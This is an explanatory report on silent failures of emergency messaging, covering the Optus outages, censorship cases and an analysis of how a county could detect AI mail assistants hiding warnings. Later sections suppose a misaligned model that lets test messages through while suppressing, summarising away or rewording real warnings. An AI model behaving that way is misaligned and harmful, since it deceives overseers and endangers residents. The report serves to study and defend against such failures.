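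Schott was harsher about Optus. She listed at least ten mistakes and attributed them to a lack of care and discipline. Surfing Complexity argues that this explains very little. In its account, the engineers carried out the procedure exactly as they had chosen and reviewed it, and the procedure was wrong. It raises the questions of why classing the work as having "no impact" seemed sensible at the time, and whether the screens made rising failure rates hard to see. Schott could not explain why Nokia picked the 2022 procedure.

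His objection matters for preventing the next failure. Firing people might help if carelessness was the main cause, and Optus's chairman did threaten dismissals. But if reasonable people kept missing the signs because of how the company had organised the work, their replacements will probably miss them too. The evidence at least partly supports him. After fifteen successful upgrades, the engineers had good reason to expect the sixteenth to succeed, and false alarms are common enough during maintenance to make the first alert easy to dismiss.

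Rogers made a similar misjudgement using an algorithm. The company had originally rated its seven-phase project as high risk. By the sixth phase, the algorithm had lowered the rating to low because the earlier phases had gone smoothly, so the change that brought the network down received less scrutiny.

### How close is this to a buried flood warning?

The Optus outage directly supports one part of the worry about AI intermediaries, that urgent messages could be lost without the operator noticing. Optus, a large company with alarms, logs and paid monitoring staff, lost hundreds of urgent messages over half a day without realising it. The company that answers the country's emergency calls did not notice either. If an assistant buried a few hundred warnings among millions of emails, the loss would be at least as hard to detect by watching totals.

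A warning buried by an assistant would be harder to notice than a failed call in the Optus outage. The company and other callers didn't know when someone's call failed, but the caller did, because the phone went silent, and so had a reason to try a neighbour's phone. If an assistant buried a flood warning, neither the flood officer nor the residents would have a reason to try another channel.

The comparison is weaker for deliberate interference. The Optus fault did affect emergency calls specifically, but only because phones register those calls differently. It could not select among them by who was calling or why. It also stayed the same while people looked for it, so a few test calls were enough to confirm it. An operator or a misaligned model hiding its interference might let test calls through, and none of these outages shows how investigators would cope with that.

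Emergency calls are also mostly separate requests for help. A failed call harms one household, and an ambulance can come without a minimum number of people taking part. Kerr County and Valencia are closer to a collective response because many people needed to move at once, but in both places officials delayed the warning and no machine altered it.

It is harder to say how often silent failures happen. The Senate inquiry that followed the Optus outage examined eight failures between 2018 and July 2026, according to Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra’s hands* (2026), but inquiries can only examine failures that somebody discovered. If the ambulance service had not contacted Optus, the gateway might have stayed locked until the upgrade the following night. A fault affecting two calls a day in one town might never be noticed.

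### What changed afterwards

Australia now has a Triple Zero Custodian, an office in the communications department that oversees the whole emergency-call system. The review of the 2023 Optus outage proposed the office, and the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The office opened in March 2025, six months before the next Optus outage, but it had no legal powers. On 10 September it asked the phone companies how they tested for outages, notified others and checked on callers. Optus's gateway failed eight days later. Parliament gave the Custodian legal powers that took effect on 31 October, according to its first progress report (Triple Zero Custodian, 2026).

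Some of the new measures address particular mistakes from September 2025:

| Measure | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Laboratory tests of phones on different networks, twice a year | Phones that do not switch |
| A shared procedure for reporting failed emergency calls | Late and contradictory notices |
| Public registers of outages | Customers who do not know about a failure |
| A simulated outage in October 2025 with over 130 participants | Poor coordination between companies and emergency services |

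In late 2025, the industry regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), also registered a code on testing networks and phones (ACMA, *Action on telco consumer protections*, 2026). Phone tests could catch the switching problem before another outage. Registers and reporting procedures only help once somebody has noticed a fault, so they would have done little during the first 13 hours. Better testing before and after network changes would address the original cause most directly, but the Custodian was still collecting information and holding meetings about it in January 2026.

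The Telstra outage was the first big test of the new arrangements. Telstra formally notified the Custodian at 7:14am, and a joint call on the disruption began six minutes later. That was much quicker than in September 2025, when the government heard from Optus after the calls were working again. But Telstra had known about problems in its network since 4:20am, so the notice still came almost three hours late. A failure that millions of people can see is also easier to report, and no large silent failure has publicly tested the reforms yet.

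Penalties have grown too. Optus and related companies paid more than A$12 million over the 2023 outage, but that did not prevent another in 2025. In July 2026 the regulator took Optus Mobile to court, alleging 1,005 breaches of two emergency-call obligations during the 2025 outage. This is a count of breaches, not callers (ACMA, 2026). At a maximum of A$250,000 per breach, the penalty could in theory reach about A$251 million.

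Other places made narrower changes. Hawaii now requires two people to approve an alert and keeps a correction ready to send. Canada's phone companies agreed in September 2022 to carry one another's emergency calls during major outages, and Texas passed a law in 2025 requiring sirens in flood-prone areas. Little public evidence yet shows how well any of these changes would work in a real emergency.

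In September 2026 the Australian Senate committee went further, recommending that the government consider a public body to take over Telstra's role in answering Triple Zero calls. It also recommended that customers be able to use a rival's network whenever their own is unavailable. Labor senators doubted that such roaming was the best way to improve access to Triple Zero, and opposition senators wanted to wait for a separate inquiry by the competition regulator.

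Roaming would have helped many people during the Telstra outage, when phones clearly could not connect. It might have helped much less during the Optus failure in September 2025. Emergency calls were already allowed to use any network, but most of them failed because the phones did not switch in time. Roaming that starts only when a network is "unavailable" has the same weakness, because Optus was available all day for everything except emergency calls.

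## What do content moderation and censorship show about selective suppression?

The locked Optus gateway blocked emergency calls regardless of who was ringing or why. Social media companies and state censors suppress messages by topic, wording or sender, which is closer to what someone would have to do to weaken a collective response without cutting everybody off. Some of their mistakes have hidden public-safety information during an emergency.

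### Filters that caught the wrong posts

In March 2020, Facebook removed legitimate news stories and posts about the coronavirus. The Japan Times (2020) reported that users saw a notice saying their posts had broken the spam rules. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, blamed a bug in an automated system that removes links to abusive websites, and said the company had restored everything. Facebook had just sent its human moderators home, and its former security chief, Alex Stamos, suspected that the software was making mistakes because fewer people were checking it. The AI Incident Database records both his suspicion and Facebook's denial that staffing played a part.

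People knew at once from the notices that their posts had been removed, and they complained in public. Their friends got no notice, so somebody who relied on Facebook for news that day would just have seen less news.

In February 2021, Facebook blocked news across Australia while fighting a proposed law that would make it pay publishers. The block also caught thousands of pages that were not news, including emergency, health and charity pages, according to UNSW's *Stuff-up or conspiracy?* (2022). This may have been a mistake. BBC's *Facebook accused of deliberately disrupting Australia emergency services* reports that fire services lost their pages during fire season and state health services lost theirs during the vaccine rollout.

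In 2022, former employees claimed that Facebook had deliberately used an overly broad blocking system as a negotiating tactic. The Wall Street Journal, which had seen internal documents, reported that the system treated a whole website as news if at least 60% of what people shared from it looked like news. A health department that posts outbreak updates all day could easily reach that threshold. The Vibes (2022) reported that Meta, Facebook's parent company, said it had meant to exempt government pages and called the accusation "categorically and obviously false".

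Both sides agree that the filter blocked pages it should have left alone, but they disagree about what staff knew and wanted. Another possibility, between accident and plan, is that a company might choose a crude filter in a hurry and then be slow to fix it because the disruption helps its case.

### Canada's wildfires without news

Canada passed a similar law in 2023, and by 9 August Meta had blocked all news on Facebook and Instagram there. A week later, officials ordered the 20,000 people of Yellowknife, in the Northwest Territories, to leave as a wildfire approached. BBC's *Wildfire evacuees frustrated by Facebook news ban in Canada* reported that many were using Facebook groups to mark themselves safe and ask for updates. In Radio Canada International's *N.W.T. wildfire evacuees say Facebook’s news ban ‘dangerous’ in emergency situation* (2023), evacuees said the block had made the emergency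 worse. Meta replied that people could still see official agencies' pages, that its Safety Check feature had reached many people in the affected towns, and that anyone could go straight to a news website.

*Old News, New Reality* (Media Ecosystem Observatory, 2024) compared a few weeks of early summer 2023 with the same weeks a year later and surveyed 1,463 adults.

| Measure | One year on |
|---|---|
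| Likes, comments and shares for Canadian news outlets on Facebook and Instagram | Down 85% |
| The same across the five main social platforms | Down 43% |
| Views of Canadian news on Facebook and Instagram | About 11 million fewer a day |
| Local outlets that had stopped posting on any platform | 212 of 713 |
| Canadians who knew about the block | 22% |

The figure for views is a rough estimate based on American data. Local outlets, which matter most in a wildfire, lost about 85% of their engagement on Facebook alone, compared with 64% for national outlets, according to *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025).

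Most surprisingly, even among people who said they used Facebook or Instagram for news, only about half had heard of the block, though Meta had announced it and politicians had argued about it for months. This was quiet degradation across a whole country, without any secrecy or AI. The researchers also found no sign that people had moved to other sources. Some users got round the block by posting screenshots of articles, and the number of screenshots tripled within four months. But during a fire, a screenshot does not update when the evacuation zone changes.

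None of these figures shows whether anyone evacuated late. The closest evidence is Blair Visscher's research on the Bush Creek East fire, which destroyed more than 270 structures in British Columbia that August. UBC Okanagan's *When the feed goes dark, distrust spreads as fast as the flames* (2026) reports her finding that 16.6% of the Facebook discussion about the fire promoted conspiracy theories, up from almost none during a major fire in 2016. Small-town newspapers declined over those seven years and much else changed, and Visscher argues that the block intensified the distrust but did not cause it. *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook’s news blackout remains* (Murray, 2026) reports that the block was still in force in November 2026.

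### What Chinese censors remove

Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts ran the best-known studies of what a government chooses to suppress. For the first, published in 2013, they downloaded more than 11 million posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before the censors could remove them, then later checked which had disappeared. They grouped the posts by topic and looked for sudden bursts of discussion.

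Chinese censors left a lot of harsh criticism of the government online. But when a burst of posts concerned a protest or another event that could bring people together offline, they tended to delete all of them, including those that supported the government. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* quotes the summary of the paper that reported this, which describes Chinese people as "individually free but collectively in chains".

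After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, a false rumour spread in Zhejiang province that iodised salt protected people against radiation, and crowds rushed to buy it. The burst of posts about the rumour was heavily censored. The posts had no connection with opposition to the state, but they were prompting many people to act at once.

In the first study, the researchers could not see posts that automated filters had stopped before publication. So in 2013 they ran an experiment, described in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014). They opened accounts on 100 sites and submitted 1,200 posts, all written by hand. Some were about current events with collective action potential, such as villagers protesting over land taken for a golf course. Others were about widely discussed government policies or scandals, such as a new rental tax. For each event they wrote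 posts for and against the government, using the same keywords, and assigned them to accounts at random.

Writing about a collective action event raised the chance of censorship by 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Whether the post supported or attacked the government made almost no difference. King and colleagues suggest that a government might tolerate criticism because it shows leaders which local officials are making people angry, so leaders can replace those officials. A post about a protest also shows readers that others are ready to act, which people near a participation threshold want to know.

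Human censors did nearly all of this selecting, usually within about a day, and keyword filters did very little. Two-thirds of the sites automatically held some posts for review, and the filters caught 40% of everything the researchers submitted. Of those posts, 63% never appeared, so about a quarter of all submissions were lost at this stage. But the filters caught posts that supported the government slightly more often than posts that attacked it, and they had almost no effect on which topics the censors finally suppressed.

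To see how censorship worked from the inside, King and colleagues set up their own Chinese social media site and asked the software company's support staff how to keep it within the rules. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. The researchers calculated from this that Chinese companies employed between 50,000 and 75,000 censors, not counting government censors.

The experiment covered only four collective action events, all more than a decade ago, and Chinese censorship has changed since. It shows what censors tried to stop, but not whether fewer people protested as a result.

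### Messages that vanish without notice

The sites in that experiment usually told an author when a post had gone into review. WeChat, China's main messaging app, gives no such warning. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, tested the app early in the pandemic and published the results in *Censored Contagion* (2020).

The researchers also examined YY, a live-streaming app. They could read its list of banned terms because the app stores the list on the user's device. On 31 December 2019, the day after doctors in Wuhan tried to warn others about a new illness, YY added 45 terms related to the illness to the list, including "unknown Wuhan pneumonia".

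WeChat checks messages on its own servers, so the researchers had to find its rules by trial and error. They sent passages from news articles to a group chat of accounts they controlled, one of them registered to a mainland Chinese phone number, and recorded which passages did not arrive. Between 1 January and 15 February 2020 they found 516 blocked combinations of keywords. Some concerned criticism of China's leaders, but others were neutral references to the official response or to Li Wenliang, one of the doctors who had given the early warning. WeChat did not tell the sender or the receiver when it blocked a message.

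WeChat's blocking of keyword combinations in 2020 is the closest documented case to a silently buried warning, because it affected private conversations about a real emergency. The researchers found 516 blocked combinations, but the true number was probably higher, since they could detect only those that occurred in the articles they tested. They could not tell how many real messages WeChat stopped, or whether the company was following specific orders or being cautious. An earlier Citizen Lab test, in 2016, had found that WeChat blocked more keywords in group chats than in conversations between two people, which fits a concern about coordination.

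### A ten-minute limit

Suppression can also work through phone settings. AirDrop sends files between nearby Apple devices without using the internet. In October 2022 a man hung banners attacking Xi Jinping from a bridge in Beijing, and people in China began using AirDrop to pass pictures of the slogans to strangers, for instance on trains.

On 9 November, Apple released an update for iPhones in mainland China that limited how long users could accept AirDrop files from everyone. They had been able to leave this option on for as long as they liked, but after the update the phone went back to accepting files only from contacts after ten minutes. A month later, Apple extended the limit to the rest of the world as a protection against unwanted files. Strangers had used AirDrop to send people obscene pictures, but that problem doesn't explain why Apple introduced the limit in China first.

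Suppose 30 of the 100 phones in a train carriage had been open to everyone all day. Under the new rule, if those 30 owners each turned the option on once in a 16-hour day, each phone would be open about 1% of the time. A stranger with a picture to share would find, on average, 0.3 open phones instead of 30. Friends and people who had arranged to share something could carry on as before. The limit mainly affected people who had never met, who are often the people that need to be reached when a crowd is growing or a street is flooding.

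Less than three weeks later, large protests broke out in several Chinese cities after a deadly fire in Urumqi. The limit did not prevent them, though nobody can tell whether they would have been larger without it.

### Russia slows its messengers

In August 2025, WhatsApp and Telegram calls in Russia still connected normally but then became too choppy for conversation. Days later, the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, confirmed that it was restricting calls on both apps to fight fraud, as Mediazona's *Russia blocks WhatsApp, Telegram calls to "fight crime"* (2025) reported. Russia's central bank had found that 15% of fraud schemes involved messaging apps and 45.6% involved phone calls. Amnesty International reports further partial restrictions on both apps in October.

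When Telegram downloads slowed in January 2026, Roskomnadzor denied adding any restrictions, though a member of parliament had explained the restrictions that same day, according to The Moscow Times (2026). In February, after users had trouble with voice notes, videos and images, Roskomnadzor admitted to new restrictions. Users in January had conflicting official accounts of the slowdown and could not easily have ruled out a weak signal or an overloaded server.

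Since 2019, Russian internet providers have had to install state-controlled equipment that can manipulate traffic. The state can use it to slow one app or one function, which makes a service tiresome to use without blocking it. Slowing a service is much less selective than Chinese censorship because it affects everybody who uses it. Telegram carried official warnings as well as private chat. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Downplays Impact of Telegram Restrictions on Frontline Communications* (2026) reports that the governor of Belgorod, a region bordering Ukraine, worried that the restrictions would cause people to miss emergency notifications during air attacks. The Insider quotes a pro-war blogger who said that air-defence crews used closed Telegram chats to tell each other where drones were flying. The Kremlin's spokesman found it hard to imagine that frontline communications depended on a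 messaging app.

The clearest claims of harm concern complete shutdowns of mobile internet, not slowed apps. The security services have also been imposing these shutdowns, sometimes for days, on the grounds that Ukrainian drones use mobile internet to navigate. The first one in Belgorod, in November 2025, surprised even the regional administration, according to Pertsev (2025). In March 2026 the governor said of such shutdowns that a lack of information "quite often leads to death, injuries and destruction", but he gave no count (*Internet Outages Costing Russian Lives, Belgorod Governor Warns*, The Moscow Times, 2026).

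The restrictions also push people towards MAX, a messenger that the government requires on all new phones. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) puts MAX at 77.5 million monthly users in February 2026, close behind WhatsApp's 80.3 million and Telegram's 95.7 million. By June, the audiences of the two foreign apps had fallen by almost half, according to Antipov (2026), in *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%*. If this continued, MAX would become a chokepoint. But in October WhatsApp's audience on Android phones grew for the first time since the blocks began, according to CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026). Many people, including officials, use both MAX and the foreign apps. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026) describes a designer who reaches WhatsApp through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides her location,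 and keeps MAX on a second phone.

### Does suppression reduce collective action?

Egypt's government cut off the internet and mobile phones early on 28 January 2011, three days into the uprising against Hosni Mubarak. In *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014), the political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued that this made the unrest worse. The shutdown affected many people who had been ignoring the protests. Others went outside to find out what was happening or to look for relatives. Because people could no longer follow events in Tahrir Square from a distance, they gathered closer to home. Hassanpour found that protests in Cairo became more dispersed that day, and the police had more trouble containing many small crowds than one large one.

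But 28 January was also a Friday, when crowds were leaving the mosques after midday prayers, and organisers had already called for a day of anger. Protests might have spread across the city even if the phones had kept working. Governments are also most likely to cut communications when they expect trouble, so shutdowns and large protests will tend to occur together even if shutdowns reduce turnout. Shutdowns make it harder for reporters to count protests too, which can hide an effect in either direction.

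Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova avoided the first of these problems in *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020). They studied VK, a Russian social network whose founder recruited its first users at his own university in St Petersburg. By chance, some cities had sent more students to that university while he was there than in the years just before or after, so VK caught on earlier in those cities for reasons unconnected with politics. When protests over a disputed election broke out in 2011, a city with 10% more VK users had about 19% more protesters.

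VK seems to have increased protests by making them easier to organise, not by making people more hostile to the government. Cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests. If so, Russia's restrictions could hinder coordination just by scattering people across several apps, even if nobody is cut off completely.

Censorship doesn't necessarily cancel this effect. In *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (2024), Qin, Strömberg and Wu found that growing use of Weibo, a Chinese network similar to Twitter, helped protests and strikes spread from city to city despite censorship.

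Hassanpour's result and the VK result could both be right, since they concern different events. A network that grows over several years helps people organise, whereas its sudden loss gives them a shared shock and a reason to go outside. Jan Rydzak's 2019 study of shutdowns in India found that they tended to come with more violent protest, while the effect on peaceful protest was unclear. Violence needs less planning than marching or sandbagging an embankment, so the same shutdown might hinder a town's flood response more than a violent protest. Residents who don't know that anything is missing would also not feel the shock that seems to have brought Egyptians onto the streets.

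### What the law asks of platforms in a crisis

Governments also want platforms to remove dangerous falsehoods and promote official advice in emergencies. The European Union's Digital Services Act has two provisions for this, aimed at platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Under Article 36, the European Commission can respond to a serious threat to public security or public health by requiring these companies to assess whether their services are adding to the threat, take proportionate measures and report back. The Commission first needs a recommendation from a board of national regulators, and its decision lasts up to three months, extendable once by up to three more. The company chooses the measures. Article 48 covers voluntary protocols that companies and authorities prepare in advance, for instance to display official information prominently.

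Ofcom, the British regulator, proposed crisis protocols in June 2025, partly in response to the riots that followed the Southport attack. Higher-risk platforms would prepare a plan for a surge of illegal content, follow it during a crisis and review the results afterwards. The largest would also give the police a dedicated contact channel. The measures would go into a code of practice, but companies can meet their legal duties in other ways if they can show that those work.

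In 2022, civil liberties groups, including European Digital Rights, objected to an early version of Article 36 because they feared that the Commission could declare an emergency by itself and then press companies to remove lawful speech. The board's role and the time limit partly address that objection. The concern returned in July 2023, after riots in France, when Commissioner Thierry Breton said that platforms could be banned if they failed to immediately delete calls to revolt. Dozens of groups asked him to clarify, and he replied that suspending a service was a last resort.

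The Zhejiang salt rumour shows why it is hard to separate moderation from censorship. It was false and caused panic buying, and a European platform might well decide to limit the spread of a similar rumour during a nuclear accident. The deletion might look the same in both places, but the rules differ on who can order it, for how long, and whether the people affected find out and can appeal. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform generally has to give users its reasons when it removes their posts or makes them less visible, whereas WeChat's users were given no reasons.

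In the flood town, an assistant that filed the county's warning with the newsletters would fall outside both laws' crisis measures. The Digital Services Act's rules for platforms don't cover email or private messaging, and Britain's Online Safety Act exempts email.

### What AI adds

Chinese censors needed tens of thousands of people because keyword filters could not tell a call to gather from a complaint that used the same words. A language model can make that distinction, and someone already seems to be trying to use one for censorship. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese database of 133,000 examples for instructing a language model to flag sensitive material, including posts about pollution, financial fraud and labour disputes. It is unclear who built the system or whether anyone used it on live posts.

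A model would also be much faster than human censors, who took up to a day to remove a post, by which time many people could have read it. Slow removal can have little effect, as it did on Facebook after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) looked at one page whose removed posts had mostly stayed up for more than a week, and estimated that deleting them prevented only 6.2% of their potential engagement. The flood officer's warning had less than four hours to work, so a censor who took a day would have been too late to stop it, whereas a model could decide whether to block it before it was delivered.

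Even an accurate filter would block many innocent messages. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is a call to act together, and that a filter blocks 95% of these calls and 1% of all other messages. Out of 100,000 messages, it would block 95 of the 100 calls, along with 999 ordinary messages. Some people who sent the ordinary messages would wonder why nobody had replied.

WeChat shows that a company can filter private chats if it can read them on its own servers. WhatsApp and Signal encrypt messages so that their servers cannot read them, which is one reason Russia has had to slow or block entire services. An assistant on the phone has to read messages after they are decrypted in order to summarise them. Whoever controls the assistant could therefore filter messages by meaning, even in conversations that a censor on the network cannot read. Nobody has documented a government doing this, and a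 government that wanted to would usually have to persuade or compel the company that owns the assistant.

The censors in these cases deleted, delayed or blocked material. An assistant can also leave a message in place and change what it appears to say. It could summarise "Meet at the embankment at six with a shovel" as "neighbours are discussing the embankment", which is accurate and calm but omits the request, the time and the shovel, so nobody could act on it. The altered prompts that changed Grok's public answers show that an operator can steer what a model writes, but there is no documented case of anyone using AI to reword people's private messages during an emergency.

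## Would people notice, and how could they check?

When one channel fails in a disaster, people are good at finding another way to reach each other. Palen and Liu (2007) found in *Citizen Communications in Crisis* that the channels people used depended largely on what still worked. They drew on decades of disaster research and their own fieldwork after Hurricane Katrina. The 2001 attacks on the World Trade Center destroyed the mobile phone antennas on its towers. City officials turned to email, text messages and internet calls, while families covered fences, cars and signposts with thousands of fliers about missing relatives. After Katrina in 2005, mobile coverage was limited and people struggled to find places to charge their phones. Large shelters set up call centres and noticeboards, and volunteers built websites to match displaced families with spare rooms.

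*"Site-Seeing" in Disaster* (Hughes, Palen and colleagues, 2008) quotes a San Diego man who relayed news of the 2007 wildfires by phone, text, Twitter, email and a form on his blog. He helped people as far away as Vermont find out about their families' homes, "because cell phone lines went down".

The 2013 attack on the Westgate shopping mall in Nairobi is weaker evidence for switching. Simon, Goldberg and colleagues (2014) collected 67,849 tweets from the four-day siege and found that officials, rescuers and the public all relied on Twitter. But their paper, *Twitter in the Cross Fire*, does not report that the phone network failed, so people seem to have added a channel without losing one. The clearest case of switching was Al-Shabaab, the armed group behind the attack, which went through three Twitter accounts in five days as Twitter kept suspending them, and joked publicly about losing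 one.

The people who switched all knew that something had failed, because their phone had no signal or their account no longer worked. A small example from Westgate shows what can happen without such a sign. Kenya's army tweeted from the first day, but its posts had no hashtags and mentioned no other accounts, so only its own followers saw them. Simon and colleagues found that the interior ministry, which was coordinating the response, did not know the army's account existed, and the ministry had no reason to look for missing messages because none had bounced.

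People who know about a danger can still look for information themselves. Palen and Liu note that when officials in China said little about the SARS epidemic in 2003, people reportedly sent each other 120 million text messages. In the flood town, heavy rain might lead residents to ask around even if their assistants had buried the warning. They would have much less reason to ask about a gas leak they could not smell.

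Silence can be hard to interpret, though. Kenya's official accounts sometimes went quiet for up to ten hours at night, probably because one person ran each account. Signs of activity can mislead too. Hughes and colleagues report that after the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech, students worked out that friends were safe by seeing them active online. That inference could have failed if an assistant had been answering messages for someone who was hurt.

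### When China blocked Instagram

On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland. Hobbs and Roberts (2017), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, measured how many people got round the block. They collected 419,279 Instagram posts from September and October that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. Anyone who posted from there after the block must have been using a VPN or a similar tool.

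The average number of people posting each day in the sample fell from 6,368 to 3,376, so about 53% carried on. VPN Express, an iPhone app, went from the 1,229th most downloaded in China to the 6th in one day. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that between 8 and 16 million people kept using Instagram. The Instagram block also led many new VPN users to join Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years, and to read blocked political pages on Wikipedia.

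The estimate in millions depends on rough assumptions about how many users tag their location and how often they post. The fall in the sample is more reliable, and it makes the case less reassuring, because nearly half of the users gave up on Instagram even though the loss was sudden, complete and obvious.

Fewer people get round a block that has become part of ordinary life. China had blocked Twitter since 2009, and before the Instagram block Hong Kong had about 65 times as many daily Twitter users per internet user as the mainland. VPNs were legal to use at the time and not very hard to get, yet earlier studies found that only 3% to 15% of Chinese internet users got round censorship. Hobbs and Roberts cite other research by Roberts, which found that people are impatient, so a small inconvenience can greatly reduce how much information they seek, particularly when they don't notice the censorship.

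Nobody has tested how people would have reacted to the Instagram episode if the loss had been hidden. If Instagram had quietly shown everyone 10% fewer posts instead, people would have had little apparent reason to download VPN Express.

### Access alone changes little

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what people do when they are given access to the uncensored internet. Their experiment ran from 2015 to 2017 with 1,400 university students in Beijing, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. They gave access to a randomly chosen group of students, while the others kept the usual censored version.

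Free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive news, but temporary encouragement did, and the effect lasted. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship, students given both encouragement and access spent 3.4 minutes a week more on leading foreign news sites than students given access alone. By the end, 23% of the newly exposed students were paying $4.50 a month to keep their access.

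The full message behind an AI summary is a little like that free access, because residents can open it but may see no reason to. In an article by the American Economic Association, Yang advised, "We need to tell people where to look." By analogy, a county might do more good by asking residents to open every official message in full than by making sure they can.

The students' knowledge also spread only modestly. If a student actively read foreign news and learned about a sensitive event, their roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly, according to Lantern. A neighbour who has read the full flood warning has a much stronger reason to pass it on than a student who has read about politics, but residents still can't assume that one well-informed household will be enough to inform the whole street.

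Demand for information can also rise quickly in a crisis, but this helps only once people know they are in one. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues found in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (2022) that the pandemic led more people in China to get round censorship, because people follow the news more closely in a crisis.

### Why summaries hide what they leave out

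A summary that is missing an instruction can still read as complete, and every summary has to leave something out. A resident who sees only "parking and rain" can't tell whether the assistant dropped eighty complaints, or seventy-nine complaints and a plea to leave.

Occasionally checking the original messages would catch few omissions in time to help. Suppose a resident gets ten summaries a day, 2% of them omit something important, and she checks one in twenty against the original messages. She would find an omission about once every hundred days.

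In conversation, people catch many mistakes by asking questions like "Which bridge?" Linguists call this repair. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites a survey of twelve languages in which repair occurred about once every 1.4 minutes.

Abbaschian's taxonomy draws on nine fields of research to list eleven ways that communication can fail. Eight mainly create a misunderstanding and two mainly make it worse. The eleventh is a failure of repair, which determines whether anyone notices. AI can remove different chances for repair depending on its task:

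| What the AI does | What people lose | Possible result in the flood town |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises | Details and tone that might have prompted a question | The clerk doesn't ask which streets must leave, because the summary mentions only river levels |
| Writes for the sender | A view of what the AI assumed the reader already knew | The email leaves out the name of the safe bridge |
| Relays between two people | Anyone placed to notice an earlier mistake | The officer and the clerk each see a sensible message, but the two messages differ |

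Abbaschian gives an invented example in which these losses build up. A head of state asks an AI assistant to write to the defence ministry but doesn't say whether the ministry should prepare an action or carry it out. The assistant chooses the more drastic reading. The ministry's assistant then treats the letter as an order, though it could have been a question. The minister reads a summary with no hedging and takes that as a sign of urgency. Each misunderstanding is ordinary, but nobody gets a chance to ask what the head of state meant.

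Older technology has caused similar trouble. When the London Ambulance Service introduced computer-aided dispatch, the system replaced some of the coordination that staff had done by radio and telephone, and calls went missing or arrived late or twice. In another study that Abbaschian describes, people talking with a chatbot sought less clarification when they used a text interface than when a person spoke its words aloud. They sought even less when they knew that the words came from a chatbot. Residents might also seek less clarification of an AI summary of a neighbour's message, but the study did not test that.

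The taxonomy draws its conclusions about AI from research on people, not from measurements of assistants in use. Those conclusions suggest how an assistant could look helpful while making unnoticed misunderstandings more common. Suppose 1,000 messages cause 100 misunderstandings and people catch 90, leaving 10 unnoticed. An assistant that writes more clearly might cut the total to 40, but if people then caught only half, 20 would go unnoticed. Residents would probably rate the assistant highly, because they would notice 20 misunderstandings instead of 90.

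### How many test messages would it take?

The county could open accounts with the common mail assistants, send test warnings to those accounts and see where they end up, instead of relying on residents' suspicions. If an assistant suppresses a share *q* of warnings at random, the chance that *n* tests all get through is (1 − *q*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one test suppressed, the county needs to send enough tests to bring that figure down to 5%.

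| Share of warnings suppressed | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

This is encouraging for groups that can tolerate some lost messages. The sandbag team usually coped with losing 10% of its calls and usually failed when it lost 20%, so 14 tests would probably expose a random loss large enough to stop the team.

However, a single lost test proves little if messages sometimes go astray anyway. Suppose 5% of warnings end up in the wrong place by accident and an assistant suppresses 10% of the rest, so that 14.5% are lost in total. To detect the suppression, the county would need to send about 110 tests instead of 29, and raise the alarm if at least ten went missing. Accidents alone would set off a false alarm about 5% of the time. With the suppression as well, the alarm would go off about 97% of the time. If the assistant suppressed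 only 1% of the rest, the number of tests needed would rise from 299 to roughly 6,200, which is too many for a town to send and check by hand. Even a clear result would show only that the loss had increased, not whether an attacker, an operator or a software update had caused it.

The formula also assumes that each test's chance of failing is independent of the others. If an assistant hid every message containing the word "evacuate", 29 identical tests would be little better than one, because they would all be hidden or all get through. Tests with the right wording would easily catch that rule, but tests using the county's own accounts might never catch a rule aimed at the keenest volunteers or at one street.

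An assistant that recognised tests and let them through would defeat the method, because no test would go missing however many the county sent. Recognising only some tests would still help hide the lost warnings. If the assistant suppressed 10% of warnings but recognised nine tests out of ten, it would suppress only 1% of tests, and the county would again need 299 of them, even with no accidental losses.

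An assistant might easily spot a test account, since nobody uses it for everyday things like writing to family or shopping. Bengio and colleagues found that AI models now regularly recognise tests, which makes this a serious concern, although nobody has documented a mail assistant doing so to hide messages. Tests can also mislead without any deceit. An assistant might rank the county's messages highly in an account that receives nothing else, but rank them low in a resident's crowded inbox.

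If test warnings look just like real ones and reach real residents, somebody may leave home because of one. Hawaii's false missile alert began when a worker mistook a drill for an attack. The county can therefore safely send realistic tests only to accounts that nobody relies on, and those accounts are also the easiest to recognise.

### Checks on real messages

Checking what happens to real messages avoids that problem, because there is no test to recognise.

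| Check | Who could run it | How long it takes | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-back | The sender and each receiver | A minute or two per person | Almost none |
| Comparing the summary with the original | The sender or any reader | A minute or two per message | None for one's own messages |
| Delivery counts | The sender or the company running the assistant | Minutes to hours | The county may learn who opened its email |
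| A second route for a sample | County staff or volunteers | About half an hour | Some households answer questions at the door |
| An outside audit of logs | A regulator or independent researchers | Weeks or months | High if auditors can read private messages |

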